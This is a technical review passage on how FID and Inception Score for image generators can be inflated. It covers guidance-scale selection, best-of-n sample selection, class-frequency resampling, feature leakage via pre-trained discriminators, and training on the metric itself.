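Recent papers often state that they choose the guidance strength by FID. They usually give it as a scale equal to 1 + w, so that 1 means no guidance. *Equivalent Flows, Unequal Learning* (2026) evaluates its models at scales from 1.0 to 3.0 in steps of 0.1 and notes the lowest FID. Its largest model reaches an FID of 1.193 at a scale of 2.2, with an IS of 272. *Read, Allocate, Route* (2026) uses a two-stage search for one of the models it compares. It first tries eight scales between 1 and 8, with 50,000 images each, and then tries smaller steps around the best one. The lowest FID was at 2.9, which the paper uses for its main comparisons.

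Luck probably contributes little to such a search. FID varies little between samples of 50,000 images, and *Read, Allocate, Route* uses the same random seed at every scale. The important effect is systematic, as with truncation. *SWIFT* (2026) collects published FIDs for ImageNet at 256 pixels, each from the best configuration that the model's developers reported. Five of them are:

| Model | FID without guidance | FID with guidance |
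|---|---|---|
| DiT-XL/2 | 9.62 | 2.27 |
| DDT-XL/2 | 6.27 | 1.26 |
| REPA | 5.90 | 1.42 |
| LightningDiT | 2.17 | 1.35 |
| REG | 1.80 | 1.36 |

Guidance changes how the models rank. DDT-XL/2 has the second-worst FID of the five without guidance and the best with it. The FIDs of the last four models range from 1.80 to 6.27 without guidance, but only from 1.26 to 1.42 with it. *SWIFT* warns that papers differ in how they pick the class labels for the test images, which alone can change FID by about 0.1. With guidance, most of the gaps between these four models are no larger than that. All the models except DiT-XL/2 also apply guidance during only part of the denoising process, which adds another setting to tune.

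The best guidance strength depends on how good the images are without guidance. In *Equivalent Flows, Unequal Learning*, the smallest model had its lowest FID at a scale of 3.0, the highest tested, while the two larger models had theirs at 2.3 and 2.2. *Acceleration of Diffusion Language Model through Discrete Average Generator* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a fast image generator. The best FID was at a guidance weight of 3.0 with four sampling steps, but at 1.5, the lowest weight tested, with eight steps, which already produce cleaner images. Precision rose and recall fell with every increase in the weight, whatever the number of steps. Stronger guidance can therefore make up for some of a weaker model's faults while reducing variety, and FID will improve as long as the gain in image quality outweighs the loss of variety.

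Choosing by FID is still much safer than choosing by IS. In Ho and Salimans's results at 128 pixels, the best FID occurs at a w of 0.3, while the best IS occurs at 4, the strongest guidance they tried. The IS reported beside a model's best FID is mostly a by-product of choosing the setting by FID.

### What the lowest FID selects

Chen examined whether the guidance strength with the best FID also gives the right amount of variety. With ZID, his alternative measure, he could tell whether generated images resemble each other more than real ones do (under-dispersion) or less (over-dispersion). He used DiT-XL/2 to generate 500 images for each of six ImageNet classes at guidance scales of 1, 2, 4 and 8.

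Averaged over the classes, FID and ZID's overall distance from the real images were both lowest at a guidance scale of 2. ZID classified the unguided images as over-dispersed and those at scales of 4 and 8 as under-dispersed. Even at a scale of 2, it classified the images as under-dispersed in all six classes. Without guidance, recall averaged 0.75 but precision was only 0.4 to 0.65, so many images fell outside the region of real ones. At a scale of 8, precision was as high as 0.89, but recall was as low as 0.025.

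A second model, SiT-XL/2, behaved in much the same way. At a guidance scale of 2, ZID indicated under-dispersion in five of the six classes and gave no direction for the sixth. Chen also tried extremely strong guidance, at a scale of 16. FID was then worse than without guidance for five classes but better for the remaining one (107.2 compared with 125.8).

He found the same tendency with truncation. For ten classes from BigGAN-deep, FID was lowest at a threshold parameter of 0.8, while ZID's distance from the real images grew with each reduction. All four settings, including the loosest, were under-dispersed according to ZID.

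The sweeps are coarse, so the ideal scale for DiT-XL/2 may lie between 1 and 2, where Chen generated no images. A finer search by FID might have found it. Each FID also has a lot of sampling error because it is computed from only 500 images, with 2,048 features each. ZID is a different statistic but uses the same Inception features, so it is only a partly independent check. It can show that images score well on FID despite a loss of variety in those features, but not whether a person looking through the images would notice the loss.

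## Keeping the best-scoring samples

Guidance changes how a model makes each image. Another way to raise the Inception Score is to generate more images than needed and discard the low-scoring ones. The model and its settings stay the same, so selection can only keep images that the model already makes.

### Filtering a GAN's samples

In the paper that introduced the score, Salimans and colleagues tested using only the top 1% of GAN samples by IS. Their workers' accuracy at telling real images from generated ones fell from 78.7% to 71.4%. Guessing would give 50%, so the filter removed about a quarter of the workers' advantage over chance. The paper doesn't state how many judgements produced these figures. If each came from 2,000, as in the paper's test on handwritten digits, the drop would be about five standard errors.

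The IS describes a whole batch, and the paper doesn't give the formula it used for single images. The natural choice is an image's own term in the average, KL(p(y|x) ‖ p(y)). This term is higher when the classifier is confident, and highest when the confident label is also rare. An image that the classifier labels with certainty scores ln 10 ≈ 2.3 if that label makes up a tenth of the batch, but ln 100 ≈ 4.6 if it makes up a hundredth. The filter may therefore have changed the mix of subjects. The workers were judging whether each picture was real, so they had little reason to notice such a change.

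### Searching for better starting noise

Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*, applied the same idea to SiT-XL, a diffusion model trained on ImageNet. Their sampler adds no randomness, so the class label and the starting noise determine each image. For every image, they drew up to 256 random starting noises, generated a candidate from each, and kept the noise whose candidate scored highest. They call this random search, also known as best-of-n sampling. Each candidate took 50 evaluations of the model and the final image took 250, so the largest search took about 50 times as many evaluations as the final image. By default they used no guidance.

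Ma and colleagues scored the candidates with another network, the selector. To raise the IS, they kept the candidate with the highest Inception probability for the requested class. A single image has no FID, so to lower the FID they started with 1,024 random images and repeatedly added whichever batch of candidates brought the average and covariance of the features closest to ImageNet's, until they had 50,000 images. Both scores improved substantially, but each was measured on images selected to improve that same score, so these tests had no held-out measure.

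Ma and colleagues then tried two other selectors, DINO and CLIP. DINO is an image network that learned its features without labels, with a simple classifier added on top. CLIP is a network trained to match images with captions, and it can classify an image by comparing it with a description of each class. With either selector, the IS kept rising as the number of candidates grew, but beyond a certain point FID suddenly got worse. Precision rose while recall fell. They call this "verifier hacking" because "verifier" is their term for a selector.

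The rise in precision means that more of the selected images had features like those of real ones, which suggests that the search was not mainly finding adversarial examples. The fall in recall shows a loss of variety, as also happens with strong guidance. Ma and colleagues also think that this loss affected FID more than overfitting to the selector did.

Keeping the best-scoring samples would cause some of this damage even if the classifier were perfect. In Barratt and Sharma's one-dimensional example, where it is perfect, keeping the point with the most confident label out of every 256 moves the right-hand class's mean from 1 to about 5 and shrinks its standard deviation to about 40% of its original value. This happens because the search picks the most recognisable members of the class and leaves out the ordinary ones.

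### How strongly best-of-n selects

The selection pressure can be measured by how far the kept images' distribution moves from the original one, using the same KL divergence as in the IS. Let u be the share of the model's images that score lower than a given image. For an unselected image, u is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n candidates falls below a value u only if all n of them do, which has probability uⁿ, so its density is n·uⁿ⁻¹. The divergence between the two distributions is

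KL = ∫₀¹ n·uⁿ⁻¹ · ln( n·uⁿ⁻¹ ) du = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The unit is the nat, the equivalent of a bit for natural logarithms. For 256 candidates, the result is about 4.55 nats. Keeping the top 1% of a large pool makes each surviving image 100 times as common, which gives ln 100 ≈ 4.61 nats. The 2016 filter and the largest search by Ma and colleagues therefore applied about the same amount of selection.

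*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives the formula as an upper bound. The true value is lower if candidates often tie, and a model that always gave the same output would not change at all. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proposes an estimate that accounts for the probability of each output. Generated images almost never repeat, so the bound should be close to the true value for them.

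The same density never exceeds n, which limits how much selection can favour rare failures. Best-of-256 makes any kind of image at most 256 times as common, so selection can find adversarial examples only if the model already makes them fairly often. Suppose one image in 1,000 fools the selector and outscores all good images. The chance that at least one of 256 candidates is of this kind is 1 − 0.999²⁵⁶, so about 23% of the kept images would be failures. If only one image in 10,000 fools the selector, the share is 2.5%.

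Selecting images uses far more information from the score than selecting models does. Keeping one of 256 candidates uses eight bits per image, or 400,000 bits for a set of 50,000, while choosing the best of 100 checkpoints uses less than seven bits in total.

In *Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling*, Riise, Kaya and Papadopoulos (2025) generated 500 images for each of 200 text prompts and scored them with three different selectors. The expected best score among k images grew slowly, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of k. The selection pressure, measured in nats, grows at nearly the same rate, so each additional nat raises the score by a similar amount.

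### Similar pressure, different results

The filter Salimans and colleagues used in 2016 made images more convincing, while a later search by Ma and colleagues, with almost the same selection pressure, made FID worse. These results are compatible because the studies measured different things. In the 2016 study, workers judged whether images looked real, and precision, the closest equivalent in the later study, also improved. Salimans and colleagues had no measure of lost variety, and FID did not yet exist. Ma and colleagues did not show their ImageNet images to people.

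The models also differed. Workers could tell that most of the 2016 GAN's images were generated, so there were many bad ones to remove. Chen's measurements suggest that SiT-XL's unguided images vary more than real ones, so mild selection can bring them closer to real images before stronger selection leaves too little variation.

The results also depend on which score is used to select images. Stecklov, El Rimawi-Fine and Blanchette (2025), in *Inference-Time Compute Scaling for Flow Matching*, searched with up to eight times the usual computation on the same SiT-XL model. Selecting by IS raised the IS and the share of images that DINO classified correctly, but did not meaningfully reduce FID. Selecting by DINO improved all three. The gain in DINO accuracy under IS selection is good evidence that the selected images were easier to recognise, not just better suited to the Inception network.

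The FID results are less certain because Stecklov and colleagues used only 1,024 images per setting. A less varied set of images has less sampling error, so a small sample can hide part of the harm from lost variety. This affected both selectors, but only DINO lowered FID. It is surprising that DINO did better than the Inception-based selector, since FID uses the Inception network's features.

Selection pressure alone is a poor guide to when selection starts to do harm. *Inference-time Scaling for Diffusion-based Audio Super-resolution* (2025) restores missing high frequencies in recordings. When it selected speech by an aesthetic score or by similarity to the speaker's voice, the word error rate stopped improving or got worse beyond about 8 to 16 candidates. At a similar pressure, Horstmann, Clouser and Khezeli (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models for Infrared Data Generation*,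 improved FID from 74.58 to 66.74 by selecting infrared street scenes with a version of CLIP that they had trained to tell infrared photographs from greyscale ones.

The table gives the pressure in each case, assuming random search:

| Output | Selector | Candidates | Pressure in nats, at most | Result on other measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 GAN | IS | Top 1% kept | 4.61 | People were fooled more often |
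| SiT-XL | DINO or CLIP | Up to 256 | 4.55 | Precision rose, recall fell, FID eventually got worse |
| SiT-XL | IS | Up to 8 | 1.20 | DINO accuracy rose, FID hardly changed |
| Speech | Aesthetics or speaker similarity | 8 to 16 | 1.20 to 1.84 | Word errors stopped falling or rose |
| Infrared scenes | Specially trained CLIP | 12 | 1.57 | FID improved |

The speech selectors did harm at less than half the selection pressure of the 2016 filter. They don't measure whether the words are intelligible, so even mild selection can favour recordings that sound pleasant but are harder to understand.

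### Searching near the starting noise

Ma and colleagues tried to limit the loss of variety by restricting the search. Their zero-order search starts from one random noise sample, generates images from a few other samples at a small fixed distance from it, moves to the sample whose image scores best, and repeats. Different starting points tend to lead to different images. Their second method, search over paths, takes partly denoised images and adds some noise back in several random ways. It then denoises each version a little further than before, keeps the best, and repeats until the images are clean.

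Both methods reduced the damage to FID "to some extent" while the IS kept rising, but this protection depended on the search staying close to its starting point. When Ma and colleagues increased the distance in zero-order search, they got the highest IS of the three distances they tried, but FID began to rise after about 1,000 model evaluations. That is enough for only about 15 candidates, at 50 evaluations each plus 250 for the final image.

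Local search may protect variety partly because it selects less effectively. Horstmann and colleagues compared the two approaches with equal computation:

| Method | Selector's score | FID |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 0.119 | 74.58 |
| Random search | 0.601 | 66.74 |
| Zero-order search | 0.421 | 69.15 |

Local search raised the selector's score 63% as much as random search did and improved FID 69% as much. Selection was still helping at this small budget, and local search mainly applied less of it than random search did.

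Ma and colleagues also tried to improve the starting noise by following the selector's gradient back through the whole denoising process. This made faster progress at first but had no significant advantage as the computation grew. Barratt and Sharma's gradient steps changed pixels freely, but Ma and colleagues changed only the noise and rescaled it after each step to keep its length normal. The diffusion model still turned that noise into an image, which probably made it hard to produce the kind of pixel pattern that fools a classifier.

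### Combining selectors

For text prompts, Ma and colleagues used FLUX.1-dev, a diffusion model with 12 billion parameters, and three selectors. The Aesthetic Score predicts how people would rate an image's visual quality, without taking the prompt into account. CLIPScore measures how well the image matches the prompt. ImageReward, which was trained on people's ratings and rankings, measures both. A fourth selector ranked the candidates by each of these scores and chose the one with the best average rank.

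The table shows random search with 96 candidates for each of 200 prompts. A separate AI model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, graded the results out of 100 and took no part in the selection:

| Selector | Aesthetic Score | CLIPScore | ImageReward | Gemini's grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.79 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 84.29 |
| Aesthetic Score | 6.38 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 86.04 |
| CLIPScore | 5.68 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 86.15 |
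| ImageReward | 5.81 | 0.74 | 1.58 | 87.09 |
| Combined | 6.06 | 0.77 | 1.41 | 88.18 |

Selecting by the Aesthetic Score made the images match their prompts slightly less well, and selecting by CLIPScore made them slightly less attractive. Both losses were under 3%, and Gemini's grade rose in every case. The combined selector got the highest grade without coming first on any of the three scores. In a separate test of the combined selector, the grade rose from 85.17 after 4 search rounds to 86.42 after 16 and 88.08 after 64, with no sign of over-optimization.

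Combining selectors does not always help. The T2I-CompBench benchmark checks whether an image shows the colours, shapes and arrangement in its prompt. ImageReward alone beat the combination in all six of its categories. The combination included Aesthetic Score, and selecting by that score lowered the results in five of the six.

Local search lost its advantage in the text-to-image tests, where both local methods got lower grades from Gemini than random search did for all four selectors. But Gemini graded only one image per prompt, so the tests could not measure the variety across repeated requests that local search is meant to preserve.

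### Guiding with one classifier and selecting with another

Adversarial examples are a more immediate danger in *Inference-time Scaling of Diffusion Models through Classical Search*, by Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025). They wanted images of a particular ImageNet class from a diffusion model that takes no class labels. At each denoising step they followed the gradient of an ordinary image classifier towards that class, and at the end they kept the best of several candidates.

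If the same classifier does both jobs, selection favours the images in which the gradient steps have fooled it most. Zhang and colleagues therefore used a second classifier to choose among the candidates. A third one, which took no part in making or choosing the images, judged how many showed the right class:

| Candidates | Right class, one classifier | Right class, two classifiers | FID, one classifier | FID, two classifiers |
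|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25.6% | 29.7% | 188.5 | 178.4 |
| 4 | 31.8% | 37.5% | 171.5 | 151.2 |
| 8 | 35.8% | 49.2% | 155.7 | 127.8 |

Selecting from four candidates with two classifiers gave better accuracy and FID than selecting from eight with one. The accuracy advantage of using two classifiers grew from 4.1 to 13.4 percentage points as the number of candidates increased. Shared errors would produce this pattern, because they matter more when selection is stronger.

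The second classifier may also have been better. It takes images 384 pixels across, compared with 224 for the first, and no run in the comparison used it for both guidance and selection. The test covered only two classes, with 256 images each, so the FIDs contain a lot of sampling error. Selecting with the guiding classifier still helped at every step up to eight candidates, so using one classifier for both jobs lost some of the benefit but did not reverse it.

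### Which selectors do the least harm

Riise and colleagues repeated the comparison of selectors on Infinity-2B, a model that builds an image in 13 steps from coarse to fine. They used the same 200 prompts as Ma and colleagues, with up to 390 candidates each. The results for random search at the largest budget were:

| Selector | Aesthetic Score | CLIPScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.06 | 0.71 | 0.94 |
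| Aesthetic Score | 7.19 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| CLIPScore | 5.83 | 0.80 | 1.09 |
| ImageReward | 6.11 | 0.72 | 1.52 |
| Combined | 6.53 | 0.75 | 1.28 |

Selecting by the Aesthetic Score lowered both of the other scores, a worse result than in Ma and colleagues' test. Selecting by ImageReward barely raised the other two scores.

On an extended version of T2I-CompBench, Riise and colleagues added LLaVA-OneVision, a model that can answer questions about images. They found the least hacking with this model and ImageReward. With 195 candidates, ImageReward was best for colours, shapes and textures, while LLaVA-OneVision was much better at spatial arrangement (0.36 against 0.27). LLaVA-OneVision took 500 milliseconds per image, compared with 25 for ImageReward.

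*(1D) Ordered Tokens Enable Efficient Test-Time Search* (2026) compared eight selectors on another model that builds images step by step. Each selector did best on its own measure, and all of them beat the unselected images on the other measures. ImageReward and HPSv2, another predictor of human preferences, had the best average ranks among single selectors, but a combination of all eight did even better.

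ImageReward probably does well because it covers more of what people want from a picture, which leaves fewer faults for the search to exploit. But like the other selectors in these comparisons, it scores one image at a time and can't detect when a candidate closely resembles images already chosen. A selector that does well on these tests could therefore still reduce variety. Ma and colleagues suggest selecting for the whole set instead, as their FID search did. A simpler version resamples images until their class frequencies match those of real data.

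## Matching ImageNet class statistics

Resampling generated images so that their class frequencies match those of real data can also lower FID without making any picture look better. In *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022) used this method to find out what lowers FID. They argued that building a GAN's discriminator on a network pre-trained on ImageNet, a common design choice, can unintentionally have the same effect.

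### What FID responds to in a picture of a face

A single further layer of the Inception network turns the 2,048 features that FID compares, f, into a score for each class,

z = Wf + b

where W is a fixed matrix and b a fixed list of numbers. A standard function called softmax then converts these scores into the class probabilities that the IS uses. The features that FID compares are therefore very close to ImageNet's classes. Across checkpoints of StyleGAN2, an FID computed from z correlated almost perfectly with the usual one.

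FFHQ is a collection of 70,000 face photographs, but ImageNet has no class for people or faces. The Inception network therefore labels the portraits by whatever else it detects, such as bow ties, seat belts or mortarboards. To get a very low FID, a face generator has to produce these objects about as often as they appear in the real photographs.

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues mapped which parts of an image most affect FID. They took the feature statistics of 49,999 generated images, added one more image, and computed how sensitive the resulting FID was to each region of the added image. In portraits, the most sensitive regions were usually outside the face, where the object named by the network's top label would be. As a check, they added noise to half of the pixels, and FID rose more when they chose the sensitive half. In pictures of cats, which have several ImageNet classes, FID responded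 more to the animal but also to background objects such as washbasins.

### Lowering FID by resampling

"The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance" matched only the top labels in its simplest test. It counted how many of 50,000 real photographs the Inception network assigned to each class, then kept StyleGAN2 images until each class had the same number as in the real set. FID fell by 8% to 11% on five datasets.

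A stronger version optimised FID directly. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues generated 250,000 candidates, five times as many as they needed, and gave each one a weight. They computed the weighted average and covariance of the features and adjusted the weights by gradient descent to minimise FID. Finally, they drew 50,000 images at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights, and measured FID again. The generator and the pixels never changed. (The dog dataset is small, so they used 25,000 candidates there.)

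They also computed the Fréchet distance with ResNet-50, which learned from ImageNet's labels, and with SwAV and CLIP, which did not:

| Dataset | FID before | FID after | Change in FID | Change, ResNet-50 | Change, SwAV | Change, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces (FFHQ) | 5.30 | 1.78 | −66.4% | −37.0% | −12.7% | −4.3% |
| Cats | 8.25 | 3.05 | −63.0% | −41.8% | −9.4% | −10.7% |
| Cars | 5.65 | 2.11 | −62.7% | −33.1% | −10.0% | −5.4% |
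| Places | 12.96 | 3.59 | −72.3% | −38.5% | −16.7% | −11.1% |
| Dogs | 10.25 | 5.92 | −42.2% | −17.1% | −5.8% | −4.9% |

The resampled images looked much the same as before, though a real improvement of this size would be easy to see. The tenth of images with the highest weights and the tenth with the lowest both contained realistic and damaged pictures in roughly equal proportions, so the weights were not mainly removing bad pictures. The small gains under CLIP could reflect a slight real improvement.

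Bias from the finite sample size explains little of the drop in FID. StyleGAN2's FID on faces was 8.31 with 10,000 images and 5.30 with 50,000, which implies a bias of about 0.75 at the larger size under Chong and Forsyth's approximation. Resampling lowered FID by 3.52. The Kernel Inception Distance, which does not have this bias, also fell, by between 87% and 96%.

To find out how much depended on the classes, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues replaced each image's features with a list of its N most probable labels, without their probabilities. They then chose weights that matched how often these labels occurred, separately and together. On faces, FID dropped quickly as N grew and levelled off slightly above the 1.78 from direct optimisation, while FID computed with CLIP features hardly changed. Matching labels from the middle of the ranking had much less effect.

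The selection may have been fairly mild. Keeping one image in five corresponds to a selection pressure of ln 5 ≈ 1.6 nats, or more if the weights were unequal, compared with about 4.6 nats for the filter Salimans and colleagues used. But an optimiser with access to FID's gradient chose the weights, and nobody would select images this way by accident. The experiment shows how much FID can improve without a visible change, but not how much of the improvement in published models is of this kind.

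### How a discriminator can leak the metric's features

Sauer, Chitta and colleagues (2021), in *Projected GANs Converge Faster*, proposed a design that could unintentionally produce such an improvement. An ordinary discriminator has to learn which image features to use while competing with the generator. Projected GAN instead passes real and generated images through a fixed, pre-trained network, randomly mixes the features from four of its layers, and trains a small discriminator on each of the four results.

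"Projected GANs Converge Faster" tests ten pre-trained networks on photographs of churches and adopts the one that gave the lowest FID, 1.65. This was an EfficientNet, a compact classifier trained on ImageNet. The paper leaves out the Inception network to avoid a strong correlation with the metric.

An EfficientNet trained on ImageNet labels may detect many of the same objects as the Inception network, which was trained on the same labels. Suppose the generated portraits contain too few recognisable bow ties. The EfficientNet's features make the shortage easy for the discriminator to detect, so the generator learns to correct it. FID then improves because the Inception network also recognises bow ties. This can happen without anyone intending it if the team keeps a component because it improved the score.

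Choosing one network out of ten takes little more than three bits of information from the score. The network's weights contain far more information, learned from ImageNet's labels. Counting the options a team tried can therefore badly understate how closely its model fits the metric.

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues tested this on FFHQ by comparing Projected GAN with StyleGAN2 at roughly equal FID and similar recall. Projected GAN's faces had many more distortions, and FID computed with CLIP features was correspondingly about 40% lower for StyleGAN2. This gap also shows that the CLIP-based metric responds to changes in quality, which could be doubted from the resampling experiment alone.

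The comparison does not isolate the cause, because Projected GAN also has a different generator, taken from FastGAN, a small, fast-training model. The human study by Sauer and colleagues included the ordinary FastGAN as well. On faces, switching from FastGAN to Projected GAN lowered FID from 12.69 to 3.08. People choosing the more realistic of two sets of samples picked FastGAN's 2% of the time, Projected GAN's 5%, and those of StyleGAN2-ADA, a version of StyleGAN2 for small datasets, 32%. Real photographs received the remaining votes. Pre-training may have improved the faces slightly, but much less than the fall in FID suggests.

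Tests of whether the labels matter have given mixed results. In the Projected GAN experiments, a ResNet-50 trained with CLIP's method gave a better FID than one trained on ImageNet's labels, 3.80 against 4.40, so a low FID does not require label training. *StyleGAN-XL* (Sauer, Schwarz and Geiger, 2022) found the opposite with a larger GAN trained on ImageNet itself. Adding a ResNet-50 trained on class labels to the existing EfficientNet feature network gave an FID of 16.16 and an IS of 49.13, compared with 18.53 and 38.26 for a ResNet-50 trained without labels. On ImageNet, though, class information may also help the generator produce the right subject.

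### The case for pre-trained discriminators

Sauer and colleagues reported that on the church photographs, Projected GAN passed StyleGAN2's best FID after 1.1 million training images, compared with 88 million for StyleGAN2. This cut training from five days to under three hours. They also reported new FID records on 22 datasets. Measuring by FID could exaggerate the speed-up for the reasons above, but the paper includes other evidence.

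The next table compares Projected GAN with StyleGAN2-ADA on ten datasets. In the human study, 28 participants ranked sheets of nine images from Projected GAN, StyleGAN2-ADA, FastGAN and the real data. The last two columns show how often each model won on realism.

| Dataset | Reduction in FID | Reduction in CLIP-FID | StyleGAN2-ADA wins | Projected GAN wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple 3D shapes (CLEVR) | 91% | 83% | 14% | 42% |
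| Faces (FFHQ) | 58% | 27% | 32% | 5% |
| Street scenes | 59% | 50% | 17% | 15% |
| Bedrooms | 87% | 72% | 5% | 16% |
| Churches | 73% | 14% | 16% | 9% |
| Paintings | 35% | 48% | 16% | 28% |
| Landscapes | 57% | 45% | 21% | 17% |
| Animal faces | 71% | 63% | 4% | 55% |
| Flowers | 36% | 40% | 17% | 25% |
| Pokémon | 35% | 29% | 10% | 38% |

People preferred Projected GAN on six of the ten datasets, and across all ten it won 25% of the time, against 15% for StyleGAN2-ADA, so its advantage is partly real. But people preferred StyleGAN2-ADA on churches and faces, where the gaps between the two reductions are largest. With so few participants and images, the smaller differences mean little.

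CLIP is also unreliable for comparing generators. On faces, it ranked Projected GAN above StyleGAN2-ADA, as FID did, while people strongly preferred StyleGAN2-ADA. *Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions* (2026) offers a possible reason: networks trained for recognition learn to ignore differences in texture and sharpness that people notice, and replacing Inception with CLIP or DINO does not fix this. *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (Stein, Cresswell and colleagues, 2023) nevertheless recommends a version of DINO after a large human study.

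Projected GAN also generated some animals that looked like good cut-outs on blurred or empty backgrounds. Sauer and colleagues suspected that the pre-trained classifier used in training caused this fault, since such networks recognise objects almost as well without a background.

In *Ensembling Off-the-shelf Models for GAN Training*, Kumari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) give a reason, independent of FID, why pre-training should help. With few training images, an ordinary discriminator memorises them and gives the generator poor feedback. Their discriminator built on DINO features was better at recognising real photographs it had not seen. They kept the original discriminator and added up to three pre-trained ones from a pool that included CLIP, DINO and networks for analysing faces, but not Inception.

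This lowered FID from 41.14 to 12.19 with 1,000 training images of cats, and from 6.86 to 3.98 with the full set of 1.6 million. The larger gain with scarce data fits their explanation. But FID still influenced the training, because they added each new discriminator to the checkpoint with the best FID so far.

Sauer and colleagues also evaluated StyleGAN-XL using the Fréchet distance computed with a randomly weighted Inception network, which had learned nothing about ImageNet's classes. At 128 pixels, StyleGAN-XL scored 1.82, against 3.80 for Dhariwal and Nichol's guided diffusion model and 6.09 for BigGAN. Its lead therefore does not depend entirely on class features, although a random network may miss much of what people see.

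### Later checks and disputes

By 2025 some researchers were listing results affected by the leak separately. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) puts StyleGAN-XL and related models under the heading "With ImageNet feature leakage". The paper's own GAN, R3GAN, uses no pre-trained network. On CIFAR-10 it had an FID of 1.96 and a recall of 0.57, while StyleGAN-XL had a better FID of 1.85 but a lower recall of 0.47.

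*Adversarial Flow Models* (2025) objects to applying this label to models trained on ImageNet itself, because Kynkäänniemi and colleagues' evidence came from other datasets. The objection has some merit, since an ImageNet generator should reproduce the ImageNet classes, whereas a face generator gains little from producing seat belts at the right frequency. But two ImageNet classifiers could still miss the same flaws in ImageNet pictures.

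*Revisiting Diffusion Models* (2025) used CLIP to check for a leak in D2O-F, a one-step generator made from a diffusion model with the help of a discriminator. The comparison is with SiD, an earlier one-step method:

| Dataset | FID, SiD | FID, D2O-F | CLIP-FID, SiD | CLIP-FID, D2O-F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1.92 | 1.56 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| FFHQ | 1.55 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| AFHQv2 (animal faces) | 1.62 | 1.24 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
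| ImageNet | 1.52 | 1.13 | 0.75 | 0.51 |

The paper concludes that leakage does not explain D2O-F's performance, which is convincing for animal faces and ImageNet, where both FID and CLIP-FID improved. On FFHQ, FID fell by almost half while CLIP-FID stayed level, which is the pattern a leak would produce. D2O-F still matched SiD's CLIP-FID there, with about 9 million training images instead of 500 million.

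FID can be a useful guide even for images that match ImageNet poorly. *Evaluating Synthetic Skin Lesion Images for Classifier Training* (2026) used FID to choose a generator's settings, then trained classifiers on the resulting images. With one classifier architecture, settings chosen by the usual FID gave a score of 0.511, against 0.485 for settings chosen by FID with DINOv2 features and 0.475 for random sampling. With another architecture, the two versions of FID were indistinguishable. Each version selected a single configuration, so the test in effect compares two guidance strengths.

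Kynkäänniemi and colleagues still consider FID dependable for following a training run, and write that FID gains from hyperparameter sweeps generally translate into better-looking images. They base the second claim on informal conversations with people who had trained more than 10,000 generative models. They see a danger mainly when comparing substantially different architectures or training methods. If they are right, early stopping and hyperparameter tuning are less harmful than Barratt and Sharma feared, at least with FID, and choosing a pre-trained component is riskier.

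### What carries over to the Inception Score

The IS is computed directly from the class probabilities, so it depends at least as much as FID does on ImageNet classes such as ties and seat belts. It also cannot detect some feature changes that FID can. The matrix W reduces 2,048 features to about 1,000 class scores, so the features can change in more than 1,000 directions without affecting any class score.

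The resampling result does not carry over directly to the IS, which is computed without real images. Suppose the network labels a tenth of real portraits "bow tie" and the rest "seat belt", always with certainty. Their IS is about 1.38. A generator whose images receive the two labels equally often, also with certainty, scores 2, the maximum for two labels. Resampling its output to match the real photographs would improve FID but lower the IS to 1.38. Resampling to raise the IS would instead favour confident labels and an even mix of them, regardless of the real data. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues did not test this.

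One change during StyleGAN-XL's development improved its FID but lowered its IS. An early version produced nearly identical images within each class, with a recall of 0.004. Sauer and colleagues replaced its class inputs with each class's average EfficientNet features. Recall rose to 0.15 and FID improved from 22.98 to 20.91, but the IS fell from 57.62 to 35.79, so choosing by the IS would have kept the collapsed version.

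Later they added a term to the generator's loss that rewarded it when another ImageNet classifier recognised the requested class. The IS rose from 56.72 to 86.21, while FID barely changed, from 12.43 to 12.24. The new term raises the IS by design, as classifier guidance does, but they took the higher IS as a sign of better images.

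## Training the generator on the score itself

StyleGAN-XL's extra loss term came from a separate classifier, so it raised the Inception Score only indirectly. The direct approach is to use the score as the loss and adjust the generator's weights along its gradient. Salimans and colleagues warned against this in 2016, after trying something similar.

### Early attempts

The closely related objective came from CatGAN, which Springenberg (2015), in *Unsupervised and Semi-supervised Learning with Categorical Generative Adversarial Networks*, introduced as a way to learn classes from unlabelled images. Its discriminator sorts images into classes instead of separating real from generated ones. Its generator minimises

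−H(y) + H(y|x)

where both entropies come from the discriminator's labels for generated images. This is −ln IS with the discriminator in place of the Inception network. The discriminator keeps learning, however. It trains to be certain about real images and uncertain about generated ones, so if the generator finds a texture that attracts confident labels, the discriminator learns to stop giving them. The Inception network never changes, so the same texture would go on working.

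Salimans and colleagues reported "less success" when they trained on such an objective, but gave no details. Their images may have been adversarial, or the training may have been unstable. Springenberg pointed out that estimating H(y) requires a large batch. He considered 100 images enough for ten classes but expected trouble with many more classes. With the Inception network's 1,000 classes, an IS computed from 100 images cannot exceed 100, however good the generator is.

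FID needs even more images, and its gradient is slow to compute because the formula contains the square root of a 2,048 × 2,048 matrix. Mathiasen and Hvilshøj (2020), in *Backpropagating through Fréchet Inception Distance*, found a way to replace this matrix with one only as wide as the batch. For 128 images, this cut the computation from 12.15 seconds per training step to 0.23. They then added FID to the usual loss of three GANs, scaled to match the discriminator's signal, and trained each GAN three times. Average FID fell from 21.81 to 11.48 on CIFAR-10, from 15.67 to 11.03 on celebrity faces and from 129.48 to 97.64 on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 model, SNGAN, now had a better FID than the 14.73 published for BigGAN, a later design.

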